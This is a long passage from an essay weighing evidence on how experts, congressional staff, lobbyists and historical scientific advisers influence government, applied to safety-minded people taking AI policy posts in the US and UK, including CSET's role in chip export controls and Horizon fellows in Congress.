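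Training also goes out of date. Ash and colleagues point out that the lectures reflected the law and economics of the 1970s, and that a course based on later scholarship would pay far more attention to data and to how people actually behave. Federal judges serve for life, so they could keep applying old lessons for many years. An official who learns about AI from a two-week course could likewise still be applying it long after researchers have changed their minds.

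Ash and colleagues credit the discipline of economics with persuading the judges. They argue that a judge can learn even from a lecturer she suspects of bias, if his academic reputation obliges him to report what the analysis shows. People teaching judges or officials about AI safety could rely on this less, since their field has no comparably settled body of theory. But the Center also sent the judges reading material and invited them to later events, and trained judges appointed by Republican presidents became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The study can't separate the effect of the lectures from the influence of the people the judges met.

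The study has two main limits as a guide to AI policy placements. First, Manne's two-week course taught judges, who already had the power to decide, so the study is better evidence about briefing agency heads than about placing a 25-year-old in a senator's office. Second, the judges chose to attend, and Manne admitted them in order of application, partly to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted. A fellowship that selects people who already worry about AI doesn't need to persuade them. It influences government through its choice of fellows, and the study doesn't measure the effect of that kind of selection.

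### What lobbyists sell

A Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist can sell her knowledge of policy and procedure, as well as access to her old boss. If the boss leaves the Senate, she keeps the knowledge, but the access loses most of its value. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, used such departures to estimate what the access was worth. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior.

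The drop could have causes other than the lost connection. A lobbyist may wind down her business at the same time as her old boss's planned retirement, or he might lose his seat in an election that turns Washington against her whole party. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a working version of the study, which found a similar sharp drop in a small group of unexpected exits and reported that the drop did not follow from earlier trends. This makes the lost connection the most likely explanation.

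The other 76% of revenue includes what clients pay for the lobbyist's other contacts and her firm's reputation, so it isn't a measure of expertise. Revenue also measures only what clients are willing to pay. A company might spend heavily on meetings that change nothing if its executives believe the meetings work or don't want to be the only firm without a lobbyist. AI companies that hire former officials may be buying knowledge, access or both, and we can't tell which from the fee alone.

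The 24% drop matters to someone planning a policy career because it suggests that some of an aide's value depends on her senator staying in office. If she spends six years earning his trust and he then loses his seat, she still understands AI, but the new senator has no particular reason to call her.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared lobbyists' connections and expertise by following politicians who changed committees. If a senator moves from a health committee to one that covers telecommunications, a lobbyist who sells expertise in health should stay with health and find another senator, while one who sells access to this senator should start working on telecommunications.

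*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, a study of US federal lobbying by Bertrand and colleagues, found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to when those politicians moved to new committees. It also found a group of experts to whom even politicians of the opposite party listened, so knowledge has some value of its own. But according to the published abstract, connections earned lobbyists extra money more consistently than expertise did. The 2011 version put this more strongly, describing the premium for being connected to many politicians as considerably larger.

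That version identified connections through campaign donations, which are an imperfect sign of a relationship because a lobbyist might donate to a senator she has known for years or to one she has just started trying to meet. Prices can also be a poor measure of what an expert contributes. A safety researcher who explains a technical flaw in a bill to both parties for free may improve the bill a good deal without earning any premium. The results mean that experts often need an introduction to legislators. An expert who works inside an office already has one, which is a point in favour of taking a post over writing reports from outside.

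### What congressional staff pass on

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) used House employment records to test whether aides influence members' work or only carry out instructions. Members who had employed the same aides in different Congresses, the two-year terms between elections, resembled each other in how much legislation they advanced and in how they voted. Montgomery and Nyhan concluded that staff have substantial effects of their own.

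However, aides choose where they work. Someone who leaves a conservative member's office will usually look for a job with another conservative, and an office that passes a lot of bills may hire from others that do the same. Researchers can control for similarities they can see, such as party, but two members may also share a temperament or a set of donors. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, there is also no consistent evidence that legislators who share personal staff vote alike more often, and some estimates suggest they do so less often.

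Staff also tell members what the public wants, and they are often wrong. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) compared senior aides' guesses with constituents' opinions. Chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices estimated local support for five proposals, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. The proposals included repealing Obamacare and, according to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' own summary, raising the federal minimum wage. The aides' errors were systematic, so averaging many guesses would not have cancelled them out.

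The survey dates from 2016 and covers about a sixth of congressional offices, presumably the ones most willing to answer. It also measured only what the aides believed. A member may know her district better than her staff do, or have decided how to vote before asking them, but if she relies on an aide who is mistaken, she will be mistaken too.

This is stronger evidence that staff matter than that any particular kind of staff would be better. A safety-minded aide who spends her evenings with people who worry about extinction could easily overestimate how many voters share that worry, while a colleague who hears mostly from software companies could underestimate it. Replacing one with the other would change what the member hears but might not make it more accurate.

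### Why most campaigns change nothing

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) drew a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government and followed each issue for four years. The sample included the dull and hopeless issues that case studies leave out, whereas studies of well-connected lobbyists and influential aides can give the impression that policy is always changing. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 "sides", or groups of allies, across these issues, about two per issue.

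According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Leech and Pfaff add that the groups with the most money were usually not the most likely to win. Existing policy had a large advantage. In a paper from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of existing policy did far less than the people who wanted change. The defenders could often just wait, since a bill that never reaches a vote leaves the law as it was.

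Money can still matter despite the small role of resources. When two rich coalitions oppose each other, money can't explain which one wins, even if neither could have taken part without it. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, money buys a place in the contest, and the concerns of the poor hardly appear on the congressional agenda. Past spending may also have shaped the laws that are now hard to change. Four years is a short time for a major reform, so some of the failures may have been early stages of later successes.

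The finding is more consistent with the studies of individuals than it seems. Suppose that 40 out of 100 campaigns normally succeed and that excellent staff work raises this to 44. That 10% increase in successes would be remarkable for a few aides, though they would still see 56 campaigns fail. A sample of 98 issues would be too small to show the improvement, because chance alone would often move the success rate by 5 points.

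The type of institution probably explains some of the difference too. A judge has to decide each case, so even a small change in her thinking will sometimes change who wins. Congress can leave a subject alone for years, and during that time an aide who understands it has no decision to influence. Some agency jobs are more like the judge's. An official who must approve or refuse each application to export advanced chips makes decisions even when Congress passes nothing, and better knowledge could affect those decisions every week.

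The advantage of existing policy also makes it easier to block new AI rules than to pass them. Someone who wants less intervention can often succeed by helping a bill to stall, but most bills would stall without her help, so she should claim little credit. Someone who wants stronger rules has to get a proposal past every committee and vote, and should expect to fail more often than not. If she succeeds, the same advantage will make her rule hard to change, which is the lock-in that Ball warned about.

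## Historical cases of scientists and economists advising governments

Researchers could measure how a course in economics affected judges because courts decide thousands of similar cases. For a one-time decision, such as whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the best evidence comes from case studies. A historian can follow a memo from the scientist who wrote it to the official who read it, find out who else wanted the same thing, and see what happened ten years later. But she can't know what the president would have decided in 1950 with a different adviser. Case studies can show that experts sometimes change large decisions, and how they do it, but not how often.

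### Epistemic communities

Much of the academic work on expert advisers uses an idea from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They may come from different disciplines, but they share:

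- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and therefore about which policies would have which results;
- standards for judging whether a claim is true;
- a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Such a community can gain influence when a government is uncertain. Ministers who hear that chemicals may be destroying the ozone layer can't tell what is in their country's interest until somebody explains what the chemicals do. The specialists they ask define the problem by interpreting the evidence. If those specialists then gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of the routine and can outlast the original alarm. Advocates of AI policy careers hope for something close to this last stage, which Haas calls institutionalisation.

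Haas didn't think experts usually get their way. He cited a study of the economists who helped plan the postwar settlement between Britain and the United States. The study found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas also noted that people can cause a disaster by acting on a shared belief that they think serves everyone, as with the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War.

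To isolate the experts' influence, Haas's contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, or compared countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that most later research concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases, which often have nothing to compare the outcome with.

Safety-minded people meet only part of Haas's definition. They share the goal of preventing a catastrophe, but Tyre and Shah disagreed about whether anyone can check that an AI system is safe, and about what governments should do. These disagreements may matter less than they seem to. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions, united mainly against their intellectual and political rivals. Some of them had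 been trying to influence nuclear policy since before the first bomb exploded.

### The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1973

In June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago tried to stop the United States from dropping an atomic bomb on a city without warning. Their committee, which James Franck chaired and which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, sent the Secretary of War a statement that became known as the Franck Report (1945). They wrote that they did not claim to be authorities on national and international policy, but thought events had put them among the few people who knew about a grave danger.

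The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report, argued that the atomic bomb could stay secret for only a few years because scientists in other countries already understood the physics. Its summary warned that without effective international control, an arms race was "certain to ensue" once the United States revealed the weapon. The report also argued that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust that international control required, so it recommended a demonstration first (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*).

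The committee had little access to anyone who could act on this. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the scientists' link to policymakers was the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb. The panel's four members, all other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Szilard would surely have dissented if he had sat on the panel, but one dissent probably would not have changed the decision.

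The Soviet Union built its own bomb with help from spies and tested it in August 1949. Franck's committee was therefore right about how long the secret would last. It is much harder to say whether a demonstration would have made the arms race less likely, since Stalin already knew about the American project.

The Manhattan Project scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run atomic energy. Scientists who wanted civilians in charge went to Washington, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, and spent months explaining the physics to members of Congress and reporters. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control. President Truman came to support the idea and signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The War Department had hoped to pass its own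 bill quickly, and without the scientists' campaign it might well have succeeded.

Civilian control changed less than the scientists had hoped. Under the new Atomic Energy Commission, the US nuclear arsenal grew to more than 1,000 weapons by 1953. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed at the United Nations.

By 1949 atomic scientists had excellent access to the US government. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, and that October all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work, and most of them feared that the bomb could become a weapon of genocide. But the first Soviet atomic test had frightened officials in Washington, and Senator Brien McMahon and other eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, were lobbying for the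 bomb. Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. A year later Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, which removed the technical objection but not the moral and strategic ones. Soviet scientists had started on their own hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

The Atomic Energy Commission used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In 1954 it revoked his security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Its stated grounds were his character and associations, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required it to investigate before giving anyone access to nuclear secrets. Scientists had campaigned for that law, and it helped remove one of the country's most famous scientists from government. The Secretary of Energy cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

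Scientists regained influence after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. President Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser and moved a committee of scientists into the White House. A nuclear test ban depended on whether each side could catch the other cheating, which scientists could investigate. They could detect explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake. After years of argument over inspections, the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

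Kennedy and Khrushchev had reasons besides scientific advice to want the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, including the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout. Scientific advisers worked out which version of the treaty the two sides could verify without inspectors. Adler credits the American arms control experts with a key role in creating the international understanding behind nuclear agreements. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after it than before.

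In 1973 President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee. Some of its members had opposed his plans for missile defence, and one member, Richard Garwin, had testified to Congress against the supersonic airliner Nixon wanted. Congress created a new White House science office three years later.

Over these 28 years, the scientists' success varied much more than their knowledge did. They failed in 1945 with poor access and in 1950 with very good access. They succeeded in 1946 and 1963, when the public supported them and a president could accept the proposal without appearing to give the Soviet Union an advantage.

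### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had more success with Nixon. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled that he got into the subject by accident. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him as a consultant in the summer of 1963 and asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, which he knew nothing about. His boss let him switch to chemical and biological weapons.

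Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, where a colonel showed him a building for producing anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the army made them, the colonel said biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was why the United States should have nothing to do with them. It could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so a cheap weapon of mass killing would take away an American advantage. An official who cared only about American power could accept this argument.

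Little happened for several years. The agency's director suggested that the White House look into the subject, and the White House replied that it was too busy. Interest grew when West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored on German soil, and the question went straight to the most senior officials in Washington. Meselson kept writing papers and visited young legislative aides, whom he found easy to meet because they were always looking for something to bring their bosses. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons.

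Meselson's big advantage was that he knew Henry Kissinger. They had met over lunch, and Meselson later joined Kissinger's arms control seminar. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Other scientists were in touch with Kissinger too. In August 1969, Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to him about a day-long meeting on chemical and biological warfare. Kissinger knew most of the 29 participants well (Slater, 1969).

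Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and he might have done so without Meselson. A nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before, Congress was asking questions, Britain had proposed a treaty, and Nixon's own Defense Secretary had requested a review of the policy. According to the Nixon Foundation, the National Security Council agreed overwhelmingly that the weapons were unnecessary. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great difficulty getting any of the armed services to want them. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, instead gives the impression that the programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years. Even so, Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and faced little opposition.

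Meselson has a better claim to have made a difference on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether they counted as biological weapons, which he had given up, or chemical ones, which the United States could still make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins, while the State Department wanted to renounce them completely. Kissinger's paper for the president offered a compromise that would have banned toxins made by organisms but allowed identical ones made by chemists.

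In *What Policy for Toxins?* (January 1970), Meselson argued for a complete ban on toxin weapons. He first accepted the military's case for keeping nerve gas, then asked whether toxins would add anything. Nerve gas penetrates the skin, so an army that fears it has to fight in cumbersome suits. A mask is enough against toxins, which don't penetrate the skin. Toxins would therefore slow enemy soldiers less, while killing large numbers of unprotected civilians. A more potent toxin would mean fewer munitions to transport, but this would matter little, because nerve gas in a European war would have required only tens of tons and the army was already using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam.

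Meselson then argued that the government would lose the credit Nixon had earned if it kept toxins. He quoted a Washington Post editorial which said that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Nixon chose the complete ban the following month. Meselson says Kissinger told him afterwards that the section on the president's authority and credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon.

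Statecraft introduces the interview by saying that Nixon made this choice because of one man. That is possible, but the evidence is Meselson's memory, more than fifty years later, of what Kissinger told him. Meselson was 94 and misquoted the editorial, a trivial slip that still shows how much the story depends on his memory. The State Department had also been recommending the same option. If Meselson had never written his paper, Nixon would still have seen a box for a complete ban and might have ticked it.

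#### The Soviet programme

In the 1970 paper, Meselson predicted that if the United States convincingly renounced biological weapons, their supporters in other countries would lose their usual argument, that the other side was making them. The renunciation did not have this effect in the Soviet Union. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large programme based on new biotechnology. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and violated it for nearly two decades. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under civilian cover. Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, describes more than forty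 sites for research, testing and manufacture in his memoir *Biohazard*.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet biochemist, helped persuade his country's leaders that genetic engineering had military uses. American and Soviet biologists had much the same knowledge, and both groups found officials willing to listen, but they pushed policy in opposite directions.

The convention had no inspections. Meselson would have liked some, but he still thinks a treaty without them is worth having. He learned from a former Soviet negotiator that when a government committee discusses whether to start a secret programme, such a treaty allows someone from the foreign ministry to ask what will happen if other countries find out. This may have discouraged some governments, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret programme.

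Meselson also misjudged the most important evidence of Soviet cheating. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence agencies concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the CIA asked Meselson to review the evidence and that he doubted the agencies' explanation. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

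Meselson had a scientific reason to accept the Soviet explanation that bad meat had caused the outbreak. As he explains in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, but people in Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over about six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, whereas people could have eaten refrigerated meat over several weeks. But the textbooks were wrong about inhaled anthrax, since studies from the 1950s had shown that it could take weeks to cause symptoms. Meselson had been right to doubt another US accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Still, he had spent years working for the ban on biological weapons, and a finding that the Soviet Union had broken it would have been unwelcome. He might not have accepted the same explanation from a government outside the treaty.

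After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk whose work helped show that he had been wrong. The team mapped where the victims had been and found nearly all of them in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Wampler and Blanton add that experts still disagreed with him about how much had escaped. He estimated less than a gram of spores, which left open the possibility of defensive research, while American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

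The United States may have lost little by renouncing biological weapons, since it kept its nuclear weapons and a defensive research programme. It could have lost much more if the Soviet Union had ever used the biological weapons it was making.

### Alfred Kahn and the end of airline regulation

Unlike Meselson, who advised from outside, the Cornell University economist Alfred Kahn took over the agency he wanted to change. In 1977 President Carter appointed him chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a major scheduled airline and approved none.

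Kahn had written a standard work on the economics of regulation and had run New York State's utility regulator. He thought airlines should compete on price. The evidence for this was unusually good, because the board had no power over flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged about half as much as regulated airlines for trips of similar length.

Kahn used the board's existing powers to let more airlines onto routes and give them more freedom to cut fares. Most of the big airlines had opposed deregulation, but once the board was opening their routes anyway, some preferred a law with a predictable timetable. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board lost control over routes and then fares, and closed at the end of 1984.

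This is the nearest historical match to Tyre's hope of making intervention "smaller and saner". An expert joined a regulator, removed rules he thought harmful, and helped abolish the agency. But much of the work was under way before he arrived. Senator Edward Kennedy had held hearings on airline fares in 1975, with the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer as his main adviser. President Ford had supported deregulation, and the board's previous chairman had started to loosen the rules. Congress also deregulated railways and trucking in 1980, though Kahn wasn't in charge of either. Carter would presumably have found another chairman who favoured competition, so Kahn's contribution was probably to make the change faster and more complete.

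Most economists think passengers on the whole paid less than they would have under the old system, although fares had also been falling before 1978. The harm fell mainly on other people. Several old airlines went bankrupt, many employees lost pay or jobs, and some small towns kept their flights only because Congress subsidised them. Kahn had not expected a few large airlines to become so dominant at their main airports, and he later criticised the government for allowing too many mergers.

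Kahn abolished controls on airline prices and competition, but the safety rules of a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, stayed in force, and flying continued to get safer. Someone who wants less regulation of AI can point to Kahn's success against rules that protected established companies. But the disputed AI rules are mostly about safety. Economists could study airline competition without federal fare controls by looking at flights within California, which were exempt. Researchers have no similar place to check whether a catastrophe happens without AI safety rules.

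### When economists' advice matters

Economists have not always done as well as Kahn. Hirschman and Berman (2014), in *Do economists make policies?*, note that people often call economics the most politically influential social science, yet economists' advice is often irrelevant to the main policy debates. They conclude that economists' influence depends on local circumstances and on how institutions are organised, and that much of it is indirect. They look for this influence in the profession's authority, the positions economists hold inside government, and the concepts and tools that policymakers use to understand a problem.

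Kahn had all three kinds of influence. His reputation made it hard to dismiss him as a politician's friend, he ran the agency, and his colleagues were learning to consider what an additional passenger cost an airline. In OUPblog's *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy*, Hirschman and Berman argue that the third kind, influence over how officials evaluate policies, explains how economists can matter even when politicians ignore their recommendations. A minister may reject an economist's advice on a new road and still judge the road by its costs and benefits, because the official form requires it.

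This kind of influence can also narrow what a government considers. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right?*, Berman describes an "economic style of reasoning" based on introductory ideas such as choice and incentives rather than on advanced research. Once agencies had adopted it, she argues, it limited policy options, especially for Democrats. For example, a Democrat who wants to give everyone a right to clean air regardless of cost will struggle in an office that expects a cost-benefit analysis.

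The LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics* offers a more cynical explanation, that economists in government gain influence by giving expert form to what powerful people already want. Carter's choice of Kahn partly fits this, since Carter wanted a chairman who would deregulate. The airlines fit it less well, because they were also powerful and most of them wanted the board to keep protecting them. Economists seem to have been useful to one group of powerful people against another.

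An idea that becomes part of a routine can outlast the person who proposed it, as with the American cities' letters. If a safety-minded official persuades her agency to adopt a flawed test for dangerous AI abilities, the agency may keep using it for years after she leaves.

### Harvard's advisers in Russia

The economists who advised Russia in the 1990s had considerable authority and direct access to senior officials. From 1992, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid the Harvard Institute for International Development to help Russia create a market economy. Andrei Shleifer, a Harvard economist born in Moscow, directed the project, and Jonathan Hay, an American lawyer, ran it in Russia. They worked closely with Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge of selling state companies.

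Russia's reformers wanted to privatise state companies fast, before the Communists could regain power. The government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, and within two years it had privatised more than 10,000 medium-sized and large companies. To get the plan through parliament, the reformers let managers and workers buy majority stakes in their own firms. Then, in 1995, the government borrowed from a few Russian banks and pledged shares in some of the country's most valuable oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the bankers acquired the companies cheaply.

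USAID's agreement with Harvard barred people on the project from investing in Russia. USAID's investigators found that Shleifer and Hay, together with Shleifer's wife and Hay's girlfriend, had invested there while the two men were advising the Russian government on its financial markets. USAID suspended the project in 1997, and in 2000 the US government sued. Shleifer argued that the ban didn't apply to him because he was a consultant who lived in Massachusetts. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that Harvard had breached its contract and that Shleifer and Hay had conspired to defraud the government. The next year Harvard agreed to pay $26.5 million, Shleifer $2 million and Hay up to $2 million. None of them admitted wrongdoing, and Shleifer kept his professorship.

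The lawsuit was about what the US government had paid for, so it didn't settle whether the advice had hurt Russians. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and life expectancy fell sharply. Joseph Stiglitz, then the World Bank's chief economist, blamed reformers and their Western advisers for privatising before Russia had the courts and regulators to stop insiders from looting companies. In *A Normal Country* (2005), Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman answered that the official figures exaggerated the collapse, and that Russia's corruption and inequality were typical of countries at its level of income. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) compared post-communist countries and linked the rise in deaths to mass privatisation, but other researchers who reanalysed the data disputed the link and pointed to alcohol.

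Harvard's advisers can't be responsible for all of it. The Soviet economy was already collapsing in 1991, and the government freed most prices in January 1992, before USAID's agreement with Harvard. The deal with managers and workers was a concession to Russian politics, and the 1995 loans were a Russian banker's idea. The reformers had their own reasons to move quickly, and would probably still have privatised fast with different advisers. The advisers are more clearly to blame for the conflicts of interest, which discredited the project and the idea that foreign experts were there to help.

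These cases also show that outside money can be a danger even when its source is public. USAID's arrangement was public and had written rules, but the people it paid still had personal investments in the market they were helping to design. An AI policy fellow who owns shares in an AI company, or expects to work for one next year, has a similar conflict of interest even if everyone knows who pays her salary.

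### Access, cover, clarity and accountability

| Case | Access | Political cover | Proposal | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | Poor, through other physicists | None during the war | Clear: demonstrate the bomb first | Little, since the work was secret |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Very good, through an official committee | Little after the Soviet test | Clear: no all-out programme | To the commission, which later punished Oppenheimer |
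| Toxins, 1970 | Very good, through a friend | Strong, since Nixon had already renounced germ weapons | One of three boxes on a form | Very little for a private adviser |
| Airlines, 1977–78 | Ran the agency | Strong, from the president and both parties | Clear: open routes, free fares | Senate, courts and public hearings |
| Russia, 1992–97 | Very good, through Chubais | Strong abroad, contested in Russia | Clear aim, but it needed working courts | To USAID, hardly at all to Russians |

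Access made success possible but far from certain. Political cover, meaning that a leader can take the advice without looking weak or foolish, better distinguishes the successes from the failures. Truman would have had to explain to a frightened country why he was leaving the hydrogen bomb to Stalin. Nixon could present the ban on toxins as keeping his word. Meselson understood this and wrote a section about it, although he says he would normally have left such things to politicians.

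Clear proposals helped Meselson and Kahn, but Franck's and Oppenheimer's committees also made clear proposals and lost. In Russia, clarity may even have done harm, because officials could follow a simple instruction like "sell the companies" without building the courts needed to make it work. Tyre worried similarly about safety reviews that nobody knows how to do well.

Accountability had little effect on whether advisers got their way, but more on how much harm their mistakes could do. Kahn had to defend his decisions in public, and airlines could challenge them in court. Almost no one outside Kissinger's staff could have caught a serious error in Meselson's private memos. The Harvard advisers answered to an American agency that took years to act, while Russians, who had far more to lose, couldn't dismiss them. But accountability can also be used to punish people for unpopular advice, as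 happened to Oppenheimer. A safety-minded official should want rules that punish hidden investments but not unpopular advice, though the people who write such rules don't always care about the difference.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember advisers who succeeded or failed dramatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experts put serious proposals to governments and 30 of them change a major decision. Historians write one book on each of 20 of the 30 who succeeded and 10 of the 970 who failed. Someone who reads all 30 books will think that advisers succeed two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 3%.

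Someone who reads only about successful advisers will also get the wrong idea about what works. If all of them had a powerful friend, she may conclude that she needs one too, but hundreds of forgotten advisers may also have had powerful friends. Meselson doubted that others could copy him. He advised going to the top, but added that he might not have managed it without knowing Kissinger.

Advisers and their admirers write much of the history, and they have reason to exaggerate one person's part in it. Quieter work can go unrecorded. If an official persuades her director to delete a harmful clause, the harm never happens and historians have nothing to write about. Famous cases could therefore lead readers to overestimate how often experts change major decisions and underestimate how often they improve minor ones.

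Anyone who uses these cases as analogies for AI also has to choose among them. Someone who wants stronger rules will think of the test ban, someone who wants fewer will think of Kahn, and someone who distrusts effective altruists will think of Harvard, and each can find real similarities. A fairer method would start with a list of advisers drawn up before the results were known. For example, the arms control agency hired six academics in the summer of 1963, including Meselson. A historian could find out what the other five recommended and whether any government followed their advice.

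## Safety-minded people in US and UK government posts since 2019

No one listed AI advisers in 2019 and tracked them afterwards. The closest substitute is the grant record of Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the early work in Washington on catastrophic risk from AI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. The main grants are public, but whether they changed what the government did is much harder to tell, and many of the claims come from unnamed people or from organisations that like to be seen as influential.

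### CSET and the chip controls

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, before it launched in 2019, and $42 million more in 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes these grants as almost all of CSET's funding, though a CSET spokesperson said the centre chose its own research projects and recommendations. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of the RAND Corporation, a much larger think tank.

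CSET's best claim to have influenced a major decision is the October 2022 export controls, in which the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. CSET researchers had studied which of those tools China couldn't make for itself. Two of those researchers, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, moved to the technology staff of Biden's National Security Council.

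The US government would probably have tightened its export rules without CSET's people. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to hold back the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSET's people more likely affected which chips and machines the rules covered than whether the rules existed.

The controls stayed in place after the change of president in 2025, but with exceptions. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November the department moved to close a loophole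 that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

Members of both parties support the controls because they worry about China. That support helps explain why the controls lasted, but it also reduces the credit that safety-minded people can claim for them. Someone who fears an arms race could also count the controls as a harm, since they are based on the idea that AI is a contest between two countries.

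### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or similar fields and helps match them with host offices. It also pays their salaries, as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows.

By October 2023, Politico had found current and former fellows in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

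Horizon's own website listed many of these placements, so nobody disputes them, but the fellows' influence is less clear. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on chip manufacturing and research, and now had a permanent job there. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down an outsider's part in their work, and Open Philanthropy's website had said that fellows would help draft legislation. But Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written.

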